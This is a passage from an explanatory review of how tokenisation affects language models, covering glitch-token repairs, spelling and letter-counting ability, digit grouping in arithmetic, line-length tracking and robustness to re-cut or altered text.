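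GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone. It encodes the text as usual and then replaces only the IDs of known glitch tokens with other IDs that decode to the same bytes. This relies on models being able to read many non-canonical sequences. For each glitch token, a program chooses the replacement in advance:

1. It looks for ways to build the string from normal tokens, adding no more than eight tokens.
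2. It estimates how often each piece, and each pair of neighbouring pieces, leads to errors, and keeps the eight most promising sequences.
3. It tries these in full prompts, discards any that fail one of three basic checks, and scores the rest on 12 other prompts.
4. It tests the best one on four new prompts. If it passes all four, the program saves the replacement. Otherwise the original token stays.

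With the default settings, the score in step 3 is

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

N_fix is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, m₊ is the number that succeeded with the original token, N_reg is the number of those that now fail, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original token succeeds on four prompts and fails on eight. A three-token replacement that repairs seven and breaks none scores 0.578. If it also breaks one, its score drops to 0.078, just above the minimum of 0.05.

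Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. The average share of glitch tokens fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token became a glitch token, but the design guarantees this, because a normal token tested by itself keeps its ID.

The share of glitch tokens that can be repaired depends heavily on what replaces them. In Qwen3.8-27B, replacing each glitch token with the two tokens from its last merge repaired 41.86% of them. Choosing the best sequence from the token's own merge history repaired 73.82%, and allowing any suitable vocabulary entries raised this to 87.50%. Splitting everything into single bytes repaired only 51.29%, even with no limit on length, so showing the model the letters does not fully explain the gain.

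Gains were smaller on other tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and placed them in questions about named things, sentences to copy and program code. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the models had already handled many of these supposed glitch tokens correctly without it. On four standard benchmarks, only 489 test items, about 1.5%, contained a token that GlitchPatch would replace. Replacing those tokens corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong.

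The best evidence that some of the original vectors were poor comes from text that follows a glitch token. The researchers compared predictions of the same 32 tokens with and without the replacement, and the prediction loss averaged 3.8% lower with it. Since the predicted tokens were identical, the improvement must come from what the model read before them, and it is not evidence about spelling.

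Tang and colleagues also placed glitch tokens in harmful requests. Their automated judge rated 23.4% of the original models' responses unsafe, and 6.1% after the replacement.

GlitchPatch has no usable replacement for about 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and very short strings. It changes only the model's input, so it does not repair tokens that the model fails to output. The developer also has to rebuild the list whenever the model changes, and rebuilding took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight processors in these tests.

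### Repairs inside the model

Earlier methods change the model's calculations. When a glitch token appears, GlitchProber adjusts the values in some middle and later layers to resemble those of normal tokens. GlitchEdit replaces the glitch token's embedding with a mixture of the original and the embeddings of nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner trains a small added component that activates when a glitch token appears, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Tang and colleagues ran all three on the same ten models.

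| Method | Average share repaired | Normal tokens broken, all models | Average preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

All four methods do little damage to the models' almost 1.6 million normal tokens, and they differ more in their repairs. An embedding edit has to give a token a better meaning in one vector, whereas GlitchPatch can use several vectors that the model already handles well. GlitchPatch's developers ran the comparison and set up the competing methods themselves, although Tang and some colleagues had also developed GlitchEdit. An independent comparison would be more convincing, particularly for GlitchProber, whose results depend on which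 layers it adjusts.

A company running a fixed model may prefer GlitchPatch because the method lets it add or remove a replacement without altering the model. A developer still training a model can prevent much of the problem. Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that represents the training data, preparing both the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

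### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each model. The three reports differ greatly in how well they support the claim.

The strongest report concerns GPT-5 and comes from a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's open-weight models, which use the same family of tokeniser. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population" that is in the vocabulary, GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word for "people" instead. As in the original discovery, the model failed to repeat a specific entry. But the two words have related meanings, so the token's vector had evidently acquired some meaning in training.

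The citation for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Models can get stuck in loops for many reasons, so the report is at most a reason to investigate whether a bad token in the input caused this one.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes something other than an undertrained token. A user sent Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below" followed by a dash, and the model responded with what looked like the rest of the user's message. The user suggests that the model was continuing an unfinished prompt, and *What Claude Saw Below*, another account from 2026, also describes the trigger as an unfinished message.

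Tests of a related trigger support this explanation. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports more than 1,300 calls to the model. Three hyphens alone, which mark a dividing line in a common text format, often led it to write a whole document. Two hyphens did not, and neither did the web-page code for a dividing line. With a system prompt saying that it was chatting with a user, the model wrote no documents in 24 attempts, compared with 7 to 10 out of 12 without any system prompt. The tests were informal, and Claude itself ran them. But strings like this are extremely common in web text and code, so a rare vocabulary entry is an unlikely cause. Confusion about where the user's message ends fits the results much better.

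### What a vocabulary reveals about training data

An odd vocabulary entry is evidence about the text used to build the tokeniser. Land and Bartolo could check this for StarCoder2, an open programming model, because its developers published that text. Several long tokens of run-together Latin filler words came from a single document, which repeated them to show how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for a Swiss German dialect, came from a list of Wordle solutions in one source file.

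OpenAI has not published the text used to build its tokeniser, but the 2025 analysis of its open-weight models found many vocabulary entries from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Such phrases must have been frequent in that text. To check whether the models had also trained on them, the analysis tested GPT-5 and four related models on about 50 unusual Chinese tokens, asking each model four times to translate the token and name its language. Each model identified some tokens every time and others never.

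The reasoning is that a model can't translate a single token if its vector never received a gradient from any text. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the token appeared somewhere in training, but it doesn't show where. The strings also appear in spam projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and in lists of words for moderators to block. Tokens with more search results on GitHub were more likely to get correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.45), but those strings may just be more common across the internet. A wrong answer is poor evidence that a token was absent, because a few occurrences may not be enough for the model to learn its meaning.

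The analysis also found, without a firm explanation, that many of these tokens had unusually long embeddings, whereas Land and Bartolo's ranking would predict unusually short ones for rarely seen tokens. Embedding length is therefore a useful warning sign in models where someone has checked it against token counts, but it is not a universal measure of how often a token occurred.

Miyashita infers things about training data from groups of tokens in output matrices. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some groups contained words that Miyashita considers unsuitable for publication. These groups were present before and after the model's further training as an assistant, so they probably date from its initial training. A related score picked out a Chinese token in GPT-OSS-120B that users already knew as a glitch token, but one known case does not show how many glitch tokens the score would miss or how many other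 tokens it would wrongly select.

Miyashita also infers from the prominence of words with the old long "s" in Gemma-2-2B that Google trained the model on a large amount of digitised historical text. But these words could also form a group because the model hardly ever saw them, since under-trained tokens have similar output rows too. Land and Bartolo found that many tokens with the long "s", such as the German "müſſen", were under-trained in Google's first Gemma models, which have a vocabulary of the same size.

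## What a model knows about the letters and digits inside a token

A token ID contains no information about spelling, yet many models can spell most of their tokens. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters a few examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and had them continue the pattern with other words. Every test word was a single token of at least five lower-case letters, so the models could not infer any letters from how the word was split. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the words perfectly, while Amber-6.7B, an open model with only 32,000 vocabulary entries, spelled 58.9% perfectly.

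### Where the knowledge comes from

Ordinary text contains several clues to spelling. Some pages spell words out letter by letter. Misspellings replace a familiar token with different ones, and related words share pieces. The same word also appears as different tokens, depending on capitals and spaces. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) counts 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. A model has to learn the spelling of each one, but they appear in similar contexts, which also connects them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier work by Kaushal and Mahowald that attributes much of what models learn about letters to this variation.

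Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested some possible sources of this knowledge by training small models on altered English text. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter.

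| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary entry always replaced by the same random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Each letter replaced at random every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The second row keeps the grammar but breaks the link between spelling and meaning, and the models lose most of their knowledge. In English, words with similar spellings, such as "slip" and "slide", often have related meanings, or they share an ending such as "-ed". Removing such endings from the training text reduced the whole-word model's accuracy by three to four points, roughly a third of its lead over guessing.

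The 58.2% in the last row is surprising because random letters contain no patterns to learn, but the tokeniser introduces some. If BPE has an early rule for joining "b" and "c", a token that ends in "b" will rarely come before one that starts with "c", because the tokeniser would usually have joined the two letters. A token's neighbours therefore provide evidence about the letters at its edges. Sato and Sasano checked this with a tokeniser whose entries were all strings of one to three letters. The probe scored 62.4%, but only 50.1% after they replaced each token with a random one of the same length.

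English spelling adds further patterns. When the researchers cut words into three-letter pieces regardless of frequency, as in ent-erp-ris-e, the probe scored 80.3% on pieces from later in a word and 50.1% on pieces that begin one. They attribute the difference to the letters before a later piece, which limit what it can be. This doesn't fully account for the gap, though, because the letters of a first piece also limit what can follow it.

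The ordinary English text in these experiments still included word lists and spelled-out words, so the experiments do not measure how much models learn from them. Larger models may rely on them more. The same probe scored 84.0% on the much larger GPT-J.

### Where the letters become readable

Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe to identify each of the first five letters of a token from its embedding alone. The probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in Llama 3 8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but did worse on each later letter. In Amber, they did poorly even on the first. The models themselves wrote the later letters much more accurately than the probes identified them.

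The researchers then applied the probes to each layer while the models were spelling. Probe accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, just under halfway through Llama 3 8B. In three of the four models, attention to the word being spelled was also highest at this layer. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the embedding stores only part of the spelling and that later layers reconstruct the rest.

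However, the comparison is biased towards the later layers. When a probe predicts the third letter of "token" from a later layer, the "t o" that the model has already written is in its context, which makes "k" easier to guess. The probe on the embedding has no access to those letters. The last layers also compute the next letter to output, so it is not surprising that a probe can detect it there.

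In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores about a word from what appears when someone asks about it. They ran 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences that only mention a word and on questions such as what its last letter is. When the sentence only mentioned the word, simple probes could read its first, last and most frequent letters from its own tokens in every model, and did so better than a baseline that used only facts such as the word's length. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the embedding, and the advantage did not reliably grow with model size.

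Asking the question added a second signal in the later half of the network, at the point where the model was about to answer. This signal did grow with model size. For the last letter, the probe's lead over the baseline in the smallest Qwen3 model was 31 points at the word and 26 at the answer. In Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was 34 at the word and 43 at the answer. Larger models seem to store only a little more about spelling than smaller ones, but to be better at using it or putting it into a readable form. But a probe shows only that information is present, and Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the models use it.

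### How many r's are there in "strawberry"?

For a long time, even large models answered that "strawberry" has two r's. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into str-aw-berry, so the model needs to have learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's, and then add the numbers. A model that had learned only whether each token contains an "r" would get two. That would explain the usual wrong answer, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

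CharBench tests such questions on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. Uzan and Pinter gave it to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and told them to answer with only a number.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% |

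Models' accuracy at counting letters hardly depends on how the tokeniser splits each word, which suggests that splitting doesn't cause most counting errors. The average correlation between a correct letter count and the number of tokens in the word was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the true count, so models did worse when there were more letters to count. But when GPT-4o had to find a letter's position, the best predictor of failure was the length of the token containing the letter (correlations of −0.25 and −0.26), which suggests that long tokens make positions harder to recover.

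These results show that how a word is split makes little difference to counting, but they don't show how well the models would count if they read letters, because all seven read tokens. The correlation with the true count could also come from a habit of giving the same low answer, which is more often right when the true count is low. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same count, typically "1", and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A preference for "1" could also explain why, in CharBench, Mistral-7B counted letters correctly 71.7% of the time but found a letter's first position only 20.8% of the time, and why its counting accuracy depended more on the true count than any other model's did.

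Probes for counts need similar caution. When Acharya and colleagues first tested whether they could read a letter count from inside a model, longer words tended to have higher counts. Word length alone therefore predicted 44% of the answers, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. They had to rebuild the test to remove this and other shortcuts.

Separating the letters is a more direct test of tokenisation. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) put spaces or commas between letters so that each became its own token. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization*, this improved counting by 13 to 40 percent in experiments with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Uzan and Pinter object that the separators also make the input longer and less like the training text, but those changes should make the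 task harder, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement. Tokenisation therefore contributes to the failures, although the exact split matters little and counting is itself difficult.

### Why writing the letters out helps

Once a model has written "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter has its own token, and the model no longer has to extract all of them from three vectors at once. If it also writes a running total, each step requires only the next letter and the previous number, both of which are in the text.

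A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can do this without being told to, but it can make mistakes along the way. In one response printed in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), the model first called "strawberry" an eight-letter word. It then listed the letters incorrectly and counted nine. Next it spelled the word correctly but still counted nine. It reached ten only when it wrote a number after every letter.

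Evidence about the newest models is mostly anecdotal. Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the leading chat models answered the standard strawberry question correctly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on variations, including one that added an extra "r" to the word and another that used an invented word. The researchers were looking for failures, so their screenshots don't show how common these are. They also published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself, which would make it a poor test of spelling. CharBench doesn't show how well the newest models can do, because it included no reasoning models and its instructions didn't allow models to write out the letters first.

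### Adding the spelling to the embedding

Instead of leaving a model to work out how its tokens are spelled, a developer can supply the spelling. Rabe and colleagues do this with "spelling bee embeddings". Besides the usual embedding for each token, the model learns a vector for each of the 256 byte values. The input vector for token t is the average of its own embedding and a combination of the vectors for its first 16 bytes:

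$$e(t)=\frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16}R_i\,b_i\right)$$

Here b_i is the vector for the i-th byte, and α scales the sum to about the same length as the token's own embedding. R_i rotates b_i by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token. Without the rotation, "dog" and "god" would have the same sum. The tokeniser and the rest of the model stay the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

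The researchers trained pairs of models, with and without the change, at nominal sizes from 44 to 816 million parameters. They estimate that an ordinary model would need about 8% more computation to reach the same prediction loss. When the largest models were given three examples, the change raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Both versions scored zero at writing words backwards.

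The spelling itself does not explain most of the improvement in prediction, as further versions of the largest model show.

| Input vector | Prediction loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 2.912 |
| Embedding plus spelling | 2.897 |
| Embedding plus spelling, without the order of the bytes | 2.899 |
| Embedding plus the spelling of a random other token | 2.901 |
| Embedding plus the first character only | 2.907 |
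| Spelling only | 2.915 |

Giving each token the wrong spelling still produced almost three quarters of the improvement, so part of the benefit may come from building input vectors out of shared parts, whatever those parts represent. The gains on the letter tasks are better evidence that the model uses the spelling, although the researchers do not report how the version with wrong spellings did on those tasks. The method is also untested in large models, which have more capacity and data to learn spelling without it.

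### Three ways to divide a number

How a tokeniser splits numbers affects how hard it is for a model to calculate with them. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among those that give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have tokens for all numbers of one, two or three digits. These tokenisers usually group digits from the left, so Llama 3.1 splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, which matches where people place commas.

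The difference matters in the sum 6748 + 5316 = 12064.

| Grouping | 6748 | 5316 | 12064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 6, 748 | 5, 316 | 12, 064 |
| From the left | 674, 8 | 531, 6 | 120, 64 |

With grouping from the right, the last tokens add up to 748 + 316 = 1064, so the answer's last token is 064, with a carry of 1. The remaining tokens and the carry give 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. Each token in the answer depends on the tokens in the same place, plus a carry.

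Grouping digits in threes from the left splits 6748 into 674 and 8, and 5316 into 531 and 6. When the model adds the two numbers, 674 and 531 represent tens. They add up to 1205, or 1206 with the carry from 8 + 6. But the answer, 12064, has an extra digit, so its first token, 120, represents hundreds. The model has to separate the 6 from 1206 and combine it with the final 4 to make the second token, 64. If the first number were 2748, the answer would be 8064, split into 806 and 4, and its tokens would have the same place values as those in the inputs. The model therefore has to work out how long the answer will be before it can write the first token.

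Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make OpenAI's models group digits from the right. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), a blog post about their results, reports that accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Singh and Strouse attribute the improvement to alignment between the digit groups in the numbers being added and those in the answer. These models date from 2023, so the figures don't show how well current models add, but the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) still cites the finding as the reason for grouping digits from the right. Trinity's developers had to replace their first pattern for grouping digits because it could take minutes to process a single document with very long strings of digits.

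Single digits avoid the alignment problem but make numbers longer. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic results. This may be because they make the output easier to learn. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, note that a model that writes 578 as one token has to calculate all three digits at once. If it writes 579, the loss does not reflect that only the last digit was wrong. A model that writes single digits gets a separate correction for each.

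One experiment tested whether the input or the output matters more by training small models to add three-digit numbers and varying the two independently. All the models wrote numbers backwards so that they could calculate the units first and carry from there. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best versions of each model.

| Input | Output | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
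| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output causes the difference, and that models with the same kind of output learn at a similar pace. The accuracy figures do not support that conclusion, because the two mixed designs did almost equally well. Using single digits in either the input or the output was nearly enough. The probes provide better evidence about the output. Just before the answer, they could read all three digits in models that wrote whole numbers, but only the first digit to be written in models that wrote single digits.

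Comparisons between models can therefore reflect their tokenisers as well as their ability to calculate. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models split numbers into tokens. In 69%, the researchers compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### Measuring a line without seeing its letters

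Models can also track how many characters they have read, which requires knowing each token's length but not its letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and computer code. The model has to predict where each line will break.

In one of their examples, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so it does not fit and the model predicts a line break. If the next word is "tin", the model writes it on the same line. Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation through the network:

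1. The embeddings contain information about the length of each token.
2. Several attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They assume about four characters per token and correct for unusually long or short ones. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, and heads in the next layer refine it.
3. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Each is sensitive to a different range of distances, and together they are more precise than any one of them.
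4. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

The model represents character counts from 1 to 150 along a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions of its vectors, rather than as one number that gets steadily larger. This keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large values or a separate dimension for each count. The model's estimate is typically off by about five characters when a probe reads it after the early layers.

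Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count inside the model, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the count.

The researchers could also mislead the model with text. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where the count may need to restart. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that caused serious errors were mainly associated with code.

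*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study of several open models, found that the number of parameters alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks. Line breaks are common in training text, and a model can often place them using an estimate that is off by a few characters. Counting letters, such as the r's in "strawberry", is a much rarer task that requires an exact answer.

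## What happens when familiar text arrives as unfamiliar tokens

A model can receive familiar text as unfamiliar tokens when the same text is split differently. For example, "lowest" can be split into lo-w-est instead of low-est. A small change to the text, such as a typo, a missing accent or a look-alike character, can also produce very different tokens. With the toy merges, swapping two letters to turn "lowest" into "lowset" changes the tokens from low-est to low-s-e-t.

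Splitting the same string into different tokens loses no information. But changing the string itself would make it harder to read even for a model without a tokeniser, so the tokeniser is not necessarily the cause of poor results on changed strings.

### The same text, cut differently

Zheng and colleagues gave three models questions from 20 standard tests of science, common sense, mathematics, reading and other skills. They encoded each question with the usual tokens, with those tokens split at random, and as single characters. The random splits divided tokens into smaller vocabulary entries, with every possible split equally likely. The table shows what share of its usual score each model kept, on average.

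| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored higher with ordinary tokens also lost less when given unfamiliar ones. Results generally got worse as the text was cut into more tokens. Splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered Qwen's scores only slightly, from 77.8% to 74.2% on one test and from 78.8% to 76.8% on another.

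These shares make the weakest model look better than it was, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a text, OLMo fell from 68.0% to 28.2% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 41% of its score, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OLMo fell from 59.5% to 30.4%, while Qwen fell only from 71.7% to 64.4%. The ability to read unfamiliar tokens therefore varies a lot between models of similar size.

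All three models kept more of their scores when they wrote out an answer than when they had to name an option immediately. When the questions were split into tokens at random, Llama kept 90.3% of its score on written answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. The models wrote in ordinary tokens even when the question was split unusually, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that having some normally tokenised text in the context helped them.

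Kaplan and others found that models' early layers assemble words from pieces, which is likely one reason models can read such text at all. Rare words and typos in the training data give them many examples to learn from.

### Tasks that improve with different cuts

Unusual tokens sometimes work better than the usual ones. Zheng and colleagues devised four tasks that depend on individual characters or digits, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them without further training.

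| Task | Usual tokens | Different cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Count the most frequent letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write five words with given initials | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of some program code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three tasks used prompts split into single characters. The arithmetic task used digits grouped in threes from the right instead of the left, which keeps the place values of the groups aligned.

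The arithmetic result is the most convincing because the number of tokens stays the same and only their alignment changes. The gain in letter counting is smaller, and the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong when every letter was a separate token. Splitting text into single characters does not help with every spelling task. It lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a test of manipulating letters, words and sentences. Some CUTE tasks involve whole words, which may account for part of the drop.

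### Why base models write nonsense

The three models in these tests were instruction-tuned, which means that developers first trained a base model to continue any text, then trained it further on examples of requests and good answers. Zheng and colleagues found that base models could not write sensible answers to prompts split into single characters. When someone who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one base model gave an on-topic but badly misspelled reply, with phrases such as "haviin gauests at your hoome".

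At most 32% of the words the base models wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Instruction-tuned versions did much better, mostly because of the first stage of their further training, in which the model learns from example answers.

To find out which part of this training mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama model on several versions of the same examples. They measured the share of common words in its answers to prompts in single characters:

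- With the normal chat template, the share was 79%.
- Without any markers between request and answer, it was 7%.
- With the markers but no requests, so that the model only continued the first part of an answer, it was 18%.

Replacing the chat template with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also worked. The model therefore seems to need both a clear boundary and training to treat the text after it as someone else's reply.

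Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both understand the prompt but treat the strange tokens as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes.

Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation. In the first, the models had to repeat a word that arrived as single characters, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, they had to choose which of two words was misspelled, when the misspelled word was in ordinary tokens and the correct one was in single characters. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The second result would be stronger with a control in which both words had their usual tokens, since the models could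 just be bad at spotting misspellings.

A test that required no writing gives better evidence that base models understand such prompts. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples and a new question, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Cutting the question into tokens at random lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science and from 81.4% to 79.5% on everyday physics. A base model can therefore still recognise the right answer to an oddly cut question, even though the same kind of model writes nonsense after an oddly cut prompt.

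### When the text itself changes

Altıntaş and colleagues used their fourteen models, which differ only in their tokenisers, to study the effects of changes to the text. The models started training from the same random values, including those for the embeddings of any tokens they shared.

The researchers wrote 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, and native speakers translated them from English into Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The speakers then altered them in ways that occur in everyday use. With 64 further questions on arithmetic and science, this produced 4,941 test items. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

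$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy on original}-\text{accuracy on altered}}{\text{accuracy on original}}$$

Drops are relative to the starting score, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 20%. The table compares the average of all fourteen models with the model that used the tokeniser from Google's ByT5, which treats each byte as a token.

| Change | Average drop | ByT5 tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
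| Decorative Unicode letters (English) | 53% | 53% |
| Farsi with vowel marks, Chinese in Latin letters with tone marks | 44% | 44% |
| Other keyboards or writing systems (not English) | 31% | 30% |
| Scientific notation and diagrams (English) | 28% | 29% |
| Typos, spacing and scanning errors (not English) | 21% | 18% |
| Typos, look-alikes, spacing and scanning errors (English) | 15% | 14% |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes (English) | 11% | 4% |

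The averages combine kinds of change that had very different effects. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones caused an average drop of only 11%, with a range of 3% to 28%. Using the wrong accent in Italian, such as "é" for "è", caused a drop of 10%, and typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s", caused a drop of 16%. The largest drop from a change of writing system was 60%, for Chinese written in Latin letters without tone marks.

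A small change to the text can rearrange the tokens. If a user leaves out the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days"), Llama 3.2's tokeniser produces gü-ns-ay-ısı, and the word for "day" is no longer a token. A mistake can also produce a more sensible split. Gemma-2's tokeniser splits "saatteki" ("in the hour") into sa-atte-ki, but splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into saat-de-ki, which separates the word for "hour" from its endings.

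Other failures have little to do with how words are split into tokens. Changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens. The misspelling is a real word with another meaning, so a model has to infer the intended word from context.

### How much the tokeniser matters

The ByT5 column helps to separate the two causes. ByT5 splits text into bytes, so changing one letter never alters how the rest of a word is split. Its drop was still about average for the three most damaging kinds of change, so most of that damage probably comes from text that the models rarely saw in training, such as Chinese in Latin letters. For English spelling and grammar mistakes, ByT5's drop was less than half the average, as one would expect if broken-up words were much of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because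 the ByT5 model trained on much less text than the others.

Decorative letters show the clearest effect of a single design choice. The tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model, uses one of the stronger forms of Unicode normalisation to convert them to ordinary letters before cutting the text. On such text, the performance of the model that used this tokeniser fell by 11%, while that of every other model fell by at least 51%. But the model with XGLM's tokeniser cannot write decorative letters or distinguish them from ordinary ones.

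TokenMonster was the most robust tokeniser, with an average drop of 17% across all kinds of change. XGLM, BLOOM, ByT5 and Comma followed with 22%, and the rest dropped 24% to 27%. TokenMonster's result is surprising because it has only 32,000 vocabulary entries and its developer built it from English text alone. It can revise a cut after looking ahead, and it tends to give a word the same tokens whether or not the word has a capital letter or a space before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result. They found no significant link between robustness and how compactly a tokeniser encodes text.

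But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 76% against an average of 84%. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered text. The estimate is about 63% for TokenMonster, and between 62% and 67% for all fourteen models. On this evidence, a developer who wants the most correct answers has little reason to prefer TokenMonster, even though it is the most robust by the chosen measure.

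Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. The drop was 26% with both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% with 7 billion. They found only modest improvements in much larger commercial-scale models and concluded that tokeniser design matters more than size. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the improvement at 7 billion parameters is as large as the difference between the Llama 3.2 tokeniser and those tied for second place.

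The small number of questions is another reason for caution. Each kind of change has an average of about 34 items, so one answer can shift a result by three percentage points. Most items are versions of the same 40 questions, so they are not independent. The models are also small base models that choose between given answers. Existing tokenisers differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say which feature caused a difference.

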